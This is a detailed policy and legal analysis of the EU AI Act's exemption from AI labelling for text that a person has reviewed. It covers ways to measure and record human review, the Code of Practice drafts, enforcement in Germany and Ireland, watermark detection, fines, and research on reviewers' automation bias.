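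The case against a separate decisive-role requirement is stronger, so a court should not add one. The argument from purpose still helps explain what "review" means. If a newspaper has decided to publish a draft whatever the editor finds, or gives her no time to act on an error, her approval is only symbolic because it cannot affect the outcome. The forty newspapers could publish without a label as long as an editor at each had examined the article and the newspaper would have corrected or dropped it if the editor had found an error.

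## Assessing and recording the human contribution

When an editor checks an AI-written article and finds nothing wrong, the published text is the same as if nobody had read it. A publisher therefore needs evidence from outside the text to show that the exemption applies. Most available measures show how much a person wrote or changed, but the exemption depends on whether someone examined the substance.

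### Share of words changed

The easiest thing to count is words. Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *NIRVANA*, recorded every keystroke of 77 US college students who wrote an essay on automation with ChatGPT built into the text editor. From these logs they calculated two ratios. The Human Contribution Ratio (HCR) is the share of words in the final essay that the student typed:

HCR = (HA − HD) / ((HA − HD) + (GP − GD))

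HA is the number of words the student typed, and HD is how many of those she later deleted. GP is the number of words she pasted from ChatGPT, and GD is how many of those she deleted.

This ratio can be misleading. A student who writes a 400-word essay, asks ChatGPT to polish it and pastes the result over her own text scores 0, although the ideas and structure are hers. Jelson and colleagues therefore added the Human Edit Ratio (HER), which is the student's share of all additions and deletions:

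HER = (HA + HD + GD) / (HA + HD + GP + GD)

If the polished essay is also 400 words long, her HER is 800/1,200, or 0.67, because the ratio counts the draft she replaced. Fourteen students who pasted in nearly everything and changed little averaged an HCR of 0.01 and an HER of 0.06. Another 11 had a similarly low HCR of 0.09 but an HER of 0.64, often because they had written their own draft before ChatGPT rewrote it.

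As Jelson and colleagues acknowledge, even the HER does not measure the effort of understanding ChatGPT's text and deciding whether to use it. A teacher may accept that gap, since she mainly wants to know whether the student did the writing. It is a serious flaw for a publisher, because the exemption can cover text written entirely by AI, as long as a person does this kind of thinking.

The share of words changed also depends on how good the draft was. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 novices edited AI-written audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. The novices contributed 33% of the result on average when the AI system had worked from a bare prompt, and 7% when it had also received professional guidelines and information about the video. The same people worked on both kinds of draft, so a low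 figure does not necessarily mean that the editor was careless. The video also mattered, since 423 of the 664 deletions from the weaker drafts came from a single video in which a narrator talked throughout.

Editors can also change a text without finding its errors. In one of the better drafts, viewers of an origami lesson were told to turn the paper 45 degrees, although the video showed a 90-degree turn. Only one of 13 editors corrected the mistake.

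*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study on climate change, compares an AI draft with the experts' final text sentence by sentence. "Retention" measures how much of the draft the experts kept, and "intervention" measures how much of the final text is human work with no counterpart in the draft. The study treats high retention and low intervention as good results because they suggest that the draft was useful. The same figures could also be a sign of nominal oversight, and they are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

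### Version history and review time

A version history stores successive drafts and shows who changed what, and when. The European Commission (2026) considers the exemption void if an AI system makes a substantive change after the review. A version history is the best evidence on this point, because a publisher can rule out such a change by comparing the approved version with the published one.

However, a version history doesn't show that an editor checked a text if the editor made no changes. It also usually attributes pasted text to the person who pasted it, so a chatbot's paragraph can look like a reporter's.

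Jelson and colleagues avoided the second problem by recording the students' ChatGPT conversations as well as their typing. They built a tool that replays each session, and two of them, both writing instructors, used it to examine how the essays behind the ratios were written. By word count, one student was a "Collaborator", a group whose essays were about half their own words. The replay showed that ChatGPT had supplied the first draft and most of the ideas, while the student made small changes to suit a personal style. Another student had asked ChatGPT for a complete essay, a request no word count could have revealed, but used the result only as a reference and wrote a different essay.

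Few newsrooms would accept such detailed monitoring. It would record everything journalists type and every question they ask a chatbot, which could expose confidential sources.

Review time is less intrusive to record, but it is better evidence that a review did not happen than that one did. An editor who approves a 400-word article four seconds after first opening it has not read it, unless she saw it somewhere else beforehand. If she keeps it open for 20 minutes, she may have been checking figures or improving sentences, or she may have been away from her desk.

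Time spent also tends to measure the same thing as word counts. In the audio description study, Do and colleagues found that people who contributed more took longer, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Editing took about 31 minutes with the weaker drafts and 14 minutes with the better ones, so a short review may only mean that the draft was good.

### Checked claims and rejected drafts

The number of claims an editor has checked is the measure closest to what the exemption requires, because the Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum for human review. The editor lists the factual claims in a text and notes which source supports each one.

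Such a list has its own weaknesses. "The council approved the €2 million plan on 12 May" contains at least three claims, so a count of "eight out of eight" depends on how the editor divides up the text. The count also does not measure the quality of the sources. If the AI system took a figure from a company's press release, checking the figure against the release will not show whether the company was right.

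A list drawn from the draft also leaves out whatever the draft left out. Do and colleagues tested two AI drafts describing a cooking video, and both omitted an on-screen instruction to add baking powder. Fourteen of the 16 people who described the video from scratch included the instruction, but only 6 of the 14 people who edited a draft added it. These were small groups of volunteers, but a news editor working through such a list could easily make the same mistake.

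A publisher can also track how many AI drafts its editors reject. Thousands of approvals without a single rejection are a reason to look more closely. But a rejection rate means little unless the publisher also knows which drafts deserved rejection. Suppose two editors each receive 200 drafts, ten of which contain a serious error, and each editor rejects nine, a rate of 4.5%. One rejects nine of the ten drafts with serious errors, while the other rejects nine accurate drafts because she finds them dull and publishes all ten bad ones.

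The rate also describes an editor's work over time, so it cannot show whether she reviewed a particular article.

### Provenance labels

Provenance labels record where a piece of content came from and what people or software did to it. The news industry has a standard vocabulary for this, IPTC's *Digital Source Type* (2024), maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council. Three of its terms are relevant here:

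- "Created using Generative AI" covers media that an AI model has produced.
- "Edited using Generative AI" covers media that someone has corrected or enhanced with such a model.
- "Human-edited media" covers media that people have corrected or enhanced with other tools.

None of these terms means that a person has checked the content. If an editor verifies every sentence of an AI-written article and changes nothing, the accurate label is still "Created using Generative AI". The vocabulary also does not show how much a person edited the content. IPTC retired its term for minor human edits in September 2024 in favour of the general term for human edits.

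The vocabulary was designed for images. IPTC also gives examples for text, but says that the main use is in image and video files.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) uses the same terms in its technical standard, which attaches a signed history to a file. In one C2PA example, the history of an AI-generated video begins with a "created" action and IPTC's term for generative AI. In another, a newspaper's media desk crops a photograph. The history can show that someone cropped the photograph, but it doesn't show whether anyone considered if it was genuine.

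A publisher could add a statement that an editor had reviewed an article. But trust in such a statement depends on who signed it, according to *Writing assertions and actions*, a Content Authenticity Initiative guide for developers who use the C2PA standard. A signature would show that the publisher had made the claim, but it would not prove that an editor had reviewed the article.

In the Code, Bontcheva and colleagues note that free-form text cannot carry metadata. A document file may contain a signed history, but that history is lost when a journalist copies a paragraph from a chatbot into the newspaper's publishing software.

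Open-source software projects, which also receive a lot of AI-written work, use a simpler method. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compares the AI policies of six such organisations. One, OpenInfra, requires contributors to label AI-written code "Generated-By" or "Assisted-By", and reviewers check the label. This method works for plain text because the label is in the project's change log rather than in the code. However, the label records only the AI's part in the work.

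LLVM, a project that develops programming tools, requires contributors to read all AI-generated code before asking others to review it. They should also be able to answer questions about the code, which Manita and Amari take to mean answering without going back to the AI system. A publisher could test its editors' contribution by asking the same of them.

### Two editors and one 400-word draft

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge from the legal standard. An AI system drafts a 400-word article about lead in the drinking water of a city's schools. Two of its eight factual claims are wrong. The draft says that three schools exceeded the legal limit, when the laboratory found five, and that the council has approved new pipes, when it has only scheduled a vote.

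Marta, who covers education for the local newspaper, checks the claims against the laboratory report and the council's agenda, and phones the water company about the one claim neither covers. She finds both errors and replaces 12 words.

Jonas, an editor at a rival newspaper, receives the same draft. He writes a livelier opening, shortens the long sentences and removes repetition, replacing 160 words in all. He checks none of the claims, and both errors remain.

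| Measure | Marta | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Words replaced | 12 of 400 (3%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| Human Contribution Ratio | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Human Edit Ratio | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Time spent | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |
| IPTC's "Human-edited media" | Applies | Applies |
| Factual claims checked | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Meets the review standard | Yes | No |

The ratios count the AI draft as pasted text and are based on the assumption that each editor typed as many words as they deleted. The sentence-level measures from the climate study would probably show no difference between the two editors, because almost every sentence in both versions still has a counterpart in the draft.

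Marta's work counts as human review under the European Commission's definition because she knows the subject, set out to examine the article's substance and checked the facts. If her newspaper holds editorial responsibility for the article, it can publish the text without a label.

Jonas wrote two-fifths of his version, but it still needs a label. He did not check the facts, so he did not carry out a human review. Even if he had the authority to reject the article, he did not exercise editorial control, because he never considered its substance. His new sentences could also have made the article less accurate. While improving the style of a line about "chili sauce", one participant in the audio description study changed the sauce to ketchup, although the video showed only an unidentified red sauce.

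LLVM's approach would quickly distinguish the two editors. If they were asked how they know that five schools exceeded the limit, Marta could name the laboratory report, but Jonas would have no answer. A year later, Marta may have forgotten or left the newspaper, so it would help if she had made a note at the time.

### What the Code asked publishers to record

The Code's drafters changed their minds about how much signatories should write down:

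| Record or rule | December 2025 draft | March 2026 draft | June 2026 final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility | Required | Required | Required |
| Overview of review measures and staff | Required | Required | Required |
| Date of review and approval | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Reference to the final approved version | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
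| Type of review or AI involvement | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Documents for individual reviews | Required | Unclear | Not required |
| Media service providers | No separate route | May rely on existing processes | May apply existing procedures |

In the December draft, Bontcheva and colleagues asked for "minimal documentation" that texts had undergone review or editorial control. This documentation would have required an entry for every text, because it included the approval date and a reference to the final version, such as a file name or web address.

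In March, Bontcheva and colleagues removed both items but still wanted documentation "demonstrating" that texts had been reviewed. The two remaining items described only the organisation, and a staff list probably could not show that someone had read a particular article.

In the final text, Bontcheva and colleagues resolve this by no longer expecting signatories to document individual reviews. Signatories must still keep internal documentation, in proportion to their size, of how they apply the labelling rules. This may include real examples of texts they reviewed, but they choose the examples and will naturally pick good ones.

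The drafters did not explain why they dropped the date and the version reference. They had decided in general to make anything beyond the Act voluntary, and Article 50(4) does not require record-keeping, so that decision may be the whole explanation. However, they removed these two items instead of making them optional. Objections from journalists may also have influenced them.

The date in the December record would have shown that the review came before publication, and the version reference would have helped to show that no AI system had changed the text afterwards. But neither would have shown what the reviewer did, since Marta and Jonas would both have entered a date and a file name.

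### The journalists' unions' objection

In a short paper opposing the December draft's record-keeping measure, the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists called the measure an "unacceptable formalisation and documentation obligation of editorial processes".

The unions' main concern is "indirect governmental oversight of editorial decisions". If a newspaper needs certain records to use the exemption, an authority has a reason to ask for them. The unions add that in Sweden and Norway the constitution protects press freedom and the law already regulates editorial control. They also see less need for new rules where the press already follows ethical standards, which apply whatever technology a journalist uses.

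The unions also argue that the measure would undermine the exemptions for journalism in data protection law. They do not explain how, but a log of who checked which claim with whom would contain personal data about journalists and their sources.

The objection is strongest against detailed records. Marta's notes might name a water company employee who spoke to her in confidence. A date and a file name reveal much less, but an authority could still learn from them how long a newspaper had held back an article about the government.

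The unions are also right to object to making records a *condition* of the exemption. Under the December draft, an editor who had checked an article thoroughly but forgotten to log the check might have had to label the article, despite having carried out the review the Act requires.

The unions instead propose presuming that certain legally responsible media outlets exercise editorial control. They do not specify whether an authority could rebut this presumption with evidence that nobody had read a text. If an authority could not, a newspaper could publish unread AI summaries without a label.

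They point out that other EU laws, such as the European Media Freedom Act in Article 18, already single out this group of media. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because Article 18 requires media organisations to declare that they review AI-generated content instead of presuming that they do.

The final Code gives the press much of what the unions wanted, but not the presumption they asked for. Under the Code, media service providers can apply their existing procedures, and the commitment on review must not affect editorial independence or the protection of sources. The Code also frees companies and public agencies from documenting individual reviews, which the unions' argument cannot justify because it rests on press freedom and on rules that bind journalists.

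### The case for recording each text

The best argument for keeping a record for each text is that the exemption applies to individual texts. If a listed company's policy requires a compliance officer to check every AI-written report, the policy cannot show whether she checked the one published on 3 March. Like Uber in the Amsterdam case, the company could show that it had reviewers but not what they did.

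Individual records would also help signatories meet their commitment to look into substantiated reports that a text lacks a label and to correct any breach without undue delay. If a reader complains about an unlabelled article from last year, the publisher has to find out whether anyone reviewed it. It can check this quickly if it kept a log, but otherwise it depends on the memory of whoever was on duty.

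Businesses have started to see a market for tools that document human review. Labrador CMS, which sells publishing software to newsrooms, warns customers that they may someday need to prove that a review took place, and says it is building a tool for this. The warning is sound, though the company has a commercial interest in making it.

Records can also create false confidence. If the software requires a tick beside "facts checked" before it publishes an article, a hurried editor will tick the box even if she hasn't checked them. A short note naming the source she used is harder to invent, and someone else can check it.

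On balance, individual records are worth keeping, but the press should not have to keep them to qualify for the exemption. The case for requiring them is stronger for companies and public agencies, because the main objection does not apply there and recording a date, a name and a file reference takes little effort.

Under the present rules, a person must review each text, but the publisher does not need proof of each review. A company that reviews every report can therefore hold exactly the same documents as one that ignores its own review policy. The Commission does not prescribe a record for each text for publishers outside the Code by Bontcheva and colleagues either. The rules may change, since the AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years.

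### A record for a small publisher

A small publisher can close most of this gap with a short policy and a simple log. Suppose a river clean-up charity with two employees occasionally publishes AI-drafted briefings on water pollution. It has signed the Code, and it is not a media service provider because publishing is a minor part of its work.

| What the charity records | Status | What it helps to show |
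|---|---|---|
| Name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility | Required by the Code | Who answers for the briefings |
| Contact details on its website, if not already public | Required by the Code | Readers can reach that person |
| Overview of its review steps and who carries them out | Required by the Code | The charity has a working process |
| Description of how it labels unreviewed text | Required by the Code | It knows when a label is necessary |
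| Reviewer's name and time of approval | Optional | A person approved the briefing before publication |
| Copy of the approved version | Optional | No AI system changed it afterwards |
| Main claims checked, with sources | Optional | The review dealt with the substance |
| What the AI system did | Optional | Why the charity needed the exemption |

The four required items can fit on one page, and the charity only has to update them when its staff or methods change. Article 50(4) itself requires none of these records, so they would be optional if the charity had not signed the Code, though the Commission would still expect it to publish contact details.

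The optional items can go into a single log entry for each briefing:

> AI drafted version 4 of the nitrate briefing. Ines reviewed and approved it on 9 June at 14:20. The figures were checked against the environment agency's spring report. The number of farms was corrected from 12 to 21 and confirmed by phone. AI made no changes after approval.

An entry like this would have distinguished Marta's contribution from Jonas's, which the word counts could not do. It records the check on the nitrate figures even though they were correct and Ines did not change them. If the charity is short of time, it could write full entries only for briefings with health or safety advice and note just the reviewer, time and version for the rest.

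A local newspaper with established editorial procedures could keep the same log but would not need to write a new policy. Its editors should leave out the names of confidential sources. An entry such as "confirmed by a second source" is enough to remind the editor what she did without identifying anyone.

Neither the Code nor the Guidelines specify how long to keep such a log. The safest choice is to keep each entry at least as long as the text is online, since someone who first reads a 2026 briefing in 2029 could still ask whether anyone reviewed it.

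## How authorities can check a claim of human review

Anyone who suspects a publisher wrongly left out a label can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act. The authority must then find out whether a person examined the text, perhaps months after publication and from whatever evidence the publisher kept.

### From a complaint to an authority

Suppose Jonas, who polished the AI-written article about lead in school drinking water without checking its facts, works for a German newspaper. A parent compares the article with the laboratory report, sees that five schools exceeded the limit, not three as the article said, and suspects that a chatbot wrote the text. Article 85 of the Act lets her complain even if her child attends none of these schools. According to the European Commission, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can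 complain, so a rival newspaper could too. Authorities can also investigate on their own initiative.

The right to complain is weaker than its counterpart in the GDPR. Under Article 85, an authority must take complaints into account in its market surveillance work. The GDPR lets a complainant go to court if a data protection authority ignores her for three months.

The complaint will almost always go to a national authority, even if the newspaper used ChatGPT. The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it enforces that provider's marking duty. It can enforce the labelling duty only when the provider is also the deployer, for example if OpenAI used ChatGPT to write an article on election law for its own website. If Jonas's article lacked both a watermark and a label, the AI Office would deal with the missing watermark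 and a German authority with the missing label. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces these duties for the EU's own institutions.

### Germany

Germany divides the supervision of published text by type of publisher. Its implementing act, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), took effect on 29 July 2026 and makes the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the default authority. The main variations are these:

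| Publisher in Germany | Supervisor | Can it be fined? |
|---|---|---|
| Listed company, for its sustainability report | Bundesnetzagentur | Yes |
| Bank, for text directly connected with a regulated financial activity | Usually BaFin, the financial regulator | Yes |
| Newspaper, for journalism or advertising | Authority named by state law | Yes |
| City health department | Authority named by state law | No |
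| Federal agency | Usually the Bundesnetzagentur | No |

The parent does not need to know any of this, because the Bundesnetzagentur also runs a central complaints office that must forward her complaint to the right authority and tell her which one it is (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

Newspapers have a separate supervisor because German constitutional law keeps media supervision apart from the state. Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz, the office of that state's premier, said an earlier draft of the act would have made the Bundesnetzagentur the general supervisor without adequately allowing for this separation. It added that EU law also requires media regulators to be independent of governments. The final act added the exception for newspapers.

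Germany's states plan to assign the task to their existing media authorities through a treaty. Under the draft, *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (Senat von Berlin, 2026), a media authority could take measures against a newspaper or magazine publisher only after hearing the German Press Council, the industry's self-regulatory body. The Council's opinion would bind the authority as long as the Council stayed within the legal limits of its discretion. For public broadcasters, their own supervisory boards would have the same role.

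This is close to what the Scandinavian journalists' unions proposed, but better designed. The unions wanted to presume that certain media exercise editorial control, whereas the German draft has other journalists and publishers examine the case. The Press Council could tell the authority that Jonas's work was copy-editing, not review. But the council might be too lenient with its own industry, and the Court of Justice would still make the final decision on what "human review" means.

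The safeguard covers print publishers, including their online articles. It does not clearly cover news sites without a print edition, although the draft involves recognised self-regulatory bodies in cases within their remit.

The state premiers agreed on the draft treaty in June 2026 and planned to sign it by January 2027. The federal act therefore took effect before the treaty that is supposed to name the authority for newspapers. The Bundesnetzagentur says the state media authorities remain responsible for the media, but a newspaper fined before the treaty takes effect could argue that no state law had yet given those authorities this power.

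### Ireland

Ireland relies more on general procedural safeguards. It has designated 15 authorities under the AI Act, including the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, according to RTÉ's *Govt designates enforcers of EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Coimisiún na Meán is the natural candidate to supervise newspapers' use of the exemption. The *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (Oireachtas, 2026) provides for a new office, Oifig IS na hÉireann, to coordinate the authorities. The Irish Act became law on 21 July 2026, but its provisions take effect only when a minister orders it.

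An Irish authority does not decide on a fine by itself. After investigating, its officers can refer a case to an independent adjudicator, who may hold an oral hearing. The publisher can appeal, and the adjudicator's decision takes effect only once the High Court has confirmed it. These steps protect a newspaper from an authority acting under political pressure, but give it no more protection than a supermarket chain. None of the Act's section headings refers to the press, journalists' sources or a role like the German Press Council's.

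The Irish Act also has a section on protecting people who report infringements. Insiders may matter more here than in most product cases, because a sub-editor may have seen colleagues approve articles without reading them, which readers cannot tell from the articles themselves.

### What the authority can ask for

The German act gives authorities the powers in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. They can demand documents and data about compliance, find out who owns a website, inspect without notice and enter business premises. The AI Act extends these powers to deployers. However, market surveillance law was written for products. An inspector who doubts a phone charger's safety certificate can test the charger again, but she cannot repeat an editor's reading of an article and can only look for evidence that it happened.

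The power to identify a website's owner is useful against anonymous publishers. If the authority finds nobody responsible for a site, it does not need to examine the review, but it will have difficulty finding someone to fine.

The publisher of Jonas's article can argue that the labelling duty never applied, for instance because no AI system wrote or rewrote the text. Otherwise it has to show that it met both conditions of the exemption. The newspaper's imprint will normally establish who holds editorial responsibility, so the publisher would then only have to prove the review.

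A sensible authority would begin with questions that reveal little about journalists' work:

1. Who reviewed the article, and when?
2. Is the published version the one that person approved?
3. How did the reviewer know that three schools had exceeded the limit?

Jonas can answer only the first two questions. Marta, who checked the same draft for a rival newspaper, could answer all three about her version without naming her confidential sources.

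An authority can also compare the number of articles published with the editors' working hours. If a website publishes 300 AI-written articles a day and employs two editors who each work eight hours, they have 3.2 minutes per article with no breaks. That might be enough to review a two-sentence weather report, but not an article on a court judgment. The authority can count the articles itself and needs only the staff rota from the publisher.

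More intrusive requests could endanger journalists' sources, which is the problem that worried their unions. The German act limits the collection of data where this would endanger sources, but an authority can override the limit in individual cases where its work requires this. The limit also applies only to data held by public bodies, so a private newspaper cannot rely on it. Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act generally forbids states to make media organisations disclose information that could identify their sources, with exceptions that a court or another independent decision-maker must authorise. Marta's newspaper could therefore black out a source's name in her notes and still show which claims she checked.

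### If the evidence is inconclusive

Many cases will be less clear than Jonas's. For example, an editor may say she read an article carefully eight months ago, with no record to confirm or disprove it.

The AI Act does not specify who must prove that the exemption applies. The European Commission expects deployers to demonstrate compliance, and people who rely on an exception usually have to show that they meet its conditions. Uber lost its case in Amsterdam partly because it had no evidence of what its reviewers did. But an authority that imposes a fine normally has to prove the breach, because a fine is a punishment.

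The best way to reconcile these principles is to require stronger evidence for a fine than for a label. A publisher that cannot produce any evidence of review should have to add a label, which is a small burden. To fine the publisher, the authority should need positive evidence that nobody reviewed the text, such as a log showing that software posted it seconds after generating it. Courts may decide otherwise, but a publisher that keeps a short note on its review of each text would avoid the dispute.

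### How signing the Code changes the check

Authorities check signatories mainly against the Code's measures, so a signatory outside the media would start by showing the short documentation that the Code requires. The Code does not require records of individual reviews, so an authority cannot treat their absence as a breach of it.

Deployers that have not signed the Code can expect more requests for information, and may have to show the authority a gap analysis, the European Commission's term for a comparison of their practices with the Code. If the river clean-up charity had not signed, it could explain in a single page, for example, that it has no written review policy because the same employee checks every briefing and logs what she checked. That log would be better evidence about a particular briefing than anything the Code requires.

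Signing the Code does not settle a complaint about a particular article. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reports that the European Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate on 8 and 9 July 2026, but adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *AI Transparency*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, makes the same point. If a listed company has an excellent policy but a former employee reports that nobody read its latest sustainability report, the authority has to examine evidence beyond the policy.

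The European Commission (2026) publishes the list of signatories. On 18 November, it had 219 names for the deployer section and 103 for the provider section, with 56 organisations in both. Deployers must sign their whole section and can't pick individual commitments.

Few large newspapers are among the signatories. The deployer list includes the Lithuanian news sites 15min, Delfi and Lrytas and several Greek ones, such as Dimokratia.gr, but none of the best-known dailies of Germany, France, Italy or Spain. Many of the other signatories are advertising agencies, consultancies and technology firms. Lufthansa, Iberdrola, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors have also signed. Established newspapers may see little to gain from signing, since the Commission already lets media service providers rely on their existing editorial procedures.

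On 3 December 2026, Germany's public broadcasters ARD and ZDF and the private broadcasters' association VAUNET presented joint guidelines on Article 50(4) (ZDF, *Öffentlich-rechtliche und private Medien stellen gemeinsame Leitlinien für KI-Kennzeichnung vor*, 2026). The guidelines sort content into three levels: no label, a general notice about AI use, and a label on the item itself.

An authority could use such rules to check whether a broadcaster follows its own procedures, but should not substitute them for the Act. ZDF says the aim is for audiences to recognise AI content, including text, that "could falsely appear to correspond to reality". That resembles the Act's test for deepfakes rather than its test for text, so a broadcaster that followed it might publish an accurate but unreviewed AI-written news report without the label the Act requires.

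### What a watermark can prove

The parent who complained about Jonas's article only suspected that AI had written it. A watermark could give her evidence, because providers must also make it possible to detect their marks.

A common kind of text watermark works through word choice. As a language model writes, it often has several suitable next words, and a secret key divides them into favoured and unfavoured ones. The model picks favoured words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers notice nothing, but a detector with the key can count the favoured words and calculate how far the total exceeds chance. If half of all words are favoured, the score is:

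z = (G − N/2) / √(N/4)

N is the number of words in the text and G is the number of favoured ones. The score z is how many standard deviations G is from the number expected by chance. A text without a watermark scores around 0, and about one in a thousand such texts would score above 3.1.

Suppose the AI system that drafted the article on lead picks favoured words 70% of the time, and that words typed by people are favoured 50% of the time. On these invented figures, the average scores would be:

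| Text | Favoured words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited AI draft, 400 words | 280 | 8.0 |
| Marta's version, 12 words replaced | 278 | 7.8 |
| Jonas's version, 160 words replaced | 248 | 4.8 |
| Unedited AI storm warning, 60 words | 42 | 3.1 |

The detector would identify both newspaper articles as AI-generated and give Marta's a higher score, even though only hers can appear without a label. A careful reviewer who finds little to correct leaves the watermark almost intact, while a careless one who rewrites for style weakens it. The score therefore doesn't measure review, and an authority that took a high score as a sign of a missing review would wrongly exempt the other article instead of Marta's.

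Real watermarks usually fade faster than in this example. In many designs, the favoured words depend on the words just before them, so replacing one word also changes which words are favoured next. If Jonas had asked a different chatbot to rephrase the whole article, little of the original watermark would have remained, though the second chatbot might have added its own.

The storm warning shows why the Code exempts short texts from watermarking. An authority that scanned 100,000 human-written posts of that length and flagged every score of 3.1 or higher would wrongly flag about 100 of them, even though a score of 3.1 looks convincing for a single warning.

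A missing watermark proves even less. Providers do not have to mark AI translations, so a translation may carry no watermark. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, so an article written with such a system in October 2026 may lawfully have none. According to the European Commission, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code's provider section, but signing does not prove that a particular product was watermarking text on a particular day.

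While each provider has its own key, a reader who doesn't know which chatbot a newspaper used may also have to try several detectors. Providers have until 2 February 2027 to make detection interoperable, according to Reed Smith.

A watermark is most useful at the start of an investigation. It can provide evidence against a publisher that denies using AI, and it gives an authority good reason to ask who reviewed the text. The German draft treaty would similarly let media authorities use automated tools to scan online text for breaches of media law, but a person would have to check each suspected breach without delay. The draft does not make clear whether a missing AI label would count as such a breach.

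### Fines

A deployer that breaches the labelling duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises the limit is whichever is lower. Broadly, these are firms with fewer than 250 staff and a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. The difference is large:

| Publisher | Annual turnover | Maximum fine |
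|---|---|---|
| Freelance journalist | €40,000 | €1,200 |
| Local newspaper, 25 staff | €2 million | €60,000 |
| Regional publisher, 240 staff | €45 million | €1.35 million |
| Regional publisher, 260 staff | €45 million | €15 million |
| International media group | €2 billion | €60 million |

Having twenty more employees can raise a regional publisher's maximum fine elevenfold. The actual fine should be far less erratic, because it must be proportionate and authorities have to consider the gravity and duration of the breach, whether it was intentional and how well the publisher cooperated. They may also reduce the fine if the publisher has carried out the Code's measures. For example, a publisher should be fined much less for one unlabelled council summary that an editor forgot to read than for a year of unlabelled articles that no editor read.

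A publisher that invents a review after the event, and reports it when an authority asks for information, risks a separate fine. Under Article 99(5), the fine for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request can be up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, and smaller firms again face the lower of the two limits. A newspaper that cannot show that anyone read an article would do better to admit it and add the label than to fill in the review log afterwards.

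Fines put less pressure on public bodies. EU institutions can be fined at most €750,000, and Germany does not fine its public authorities at all. If a German civil protection agency sends out AI-generated flood warnings that no official has read, the market surveillance authority can still inform the body that oversees the agency and demand a correction. But there is no threat of a fine for some of the texts in which an unnoticed error could do the most harm.

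Market surveillance authorities were also not the main source of scrutiny at first. In August 2026, Reed Smith wrote that enforcement of Article 50 had not yet begun and that questions about synthetic content were coming mostly from consumer and data protection authorities. Those authorities keep their own powers, so a company that misleads customers with an AI-written report nobody read could face a consumer protection case as well as a fine for the missing label.

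## How well people review AI-generated text

An authority may be able to establish that an editor checked an article, but not how many errors the editor would normally catch. The exemption makes most sense if careful reviewers catch nearly all errors, because readers of a reviewed text get no notice that AI wrote it. But in experiments published since 2025, people who checked AI drafts missed many errors and approved wording that misrepresented their own views, although some ways of organising the work seemed to help.

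### How a review becomes nominal

The best-studied cause is automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, distinguishes errors of commission, in which people accept something wrong, from errors of omission, in which they fail to notice a problem the machine missed. An editor makes an error of commission if she approves an invented quotation, and an error of omission if she does not notice that the AI system left out a condition of a council's decision.

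*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias in radiology. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures directly to medical practice, and they apply even less directly to newsrooms, where an editor can look up most facts. But an editor who reads a draft without its sources has nothing to compare it with, whereas the radiologists had the image in front of them.

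Fluent prose may make AI-generated text harder to review. Editors often treat a clumsy sentence as a sign that the writer did not understand the subject, but AI drafts rarely contain such sentences. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect of fluent language plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

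Mitchell and colleagues write mainly about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and repeatedly ask their users for permission. Users who get many of these requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. An editor with forty drafts to review and an hour until the deadline is in much the same position. The work is also dull. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the researcher Preum warns that doctors could spend their mental energy "playing AI janitor".

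Reviewers can also lose skill, though this happens more gradually. In 1983 Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. A reporter who has let an AI system write her court reports for two years has had little practice in working out what a judgment decides, which is the skill she needs to check the next report. Mitchell and colleagues collect evidence of such losses, but much of it comes from other kinds of work, and none of the studies they describe followed a newsroom over several years.

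Finally, the draft limits what a reviewer thinks of. People agree with a machine's answer more often if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with an AI assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluate and elaborate on the ideas it offers. Most of the novices who edited an AI description of a cooking video never added the missing baking powder, perhaps because they were judging the sentences on the screen, none of which was wrong.

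### Physicians, journalists and planted errors

The most direct way to measure how well people review text is to hide errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers miss. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician received 18 messages from fictitious patients, along with AI-generated replies to edit and send. Four of the replies contained errors.

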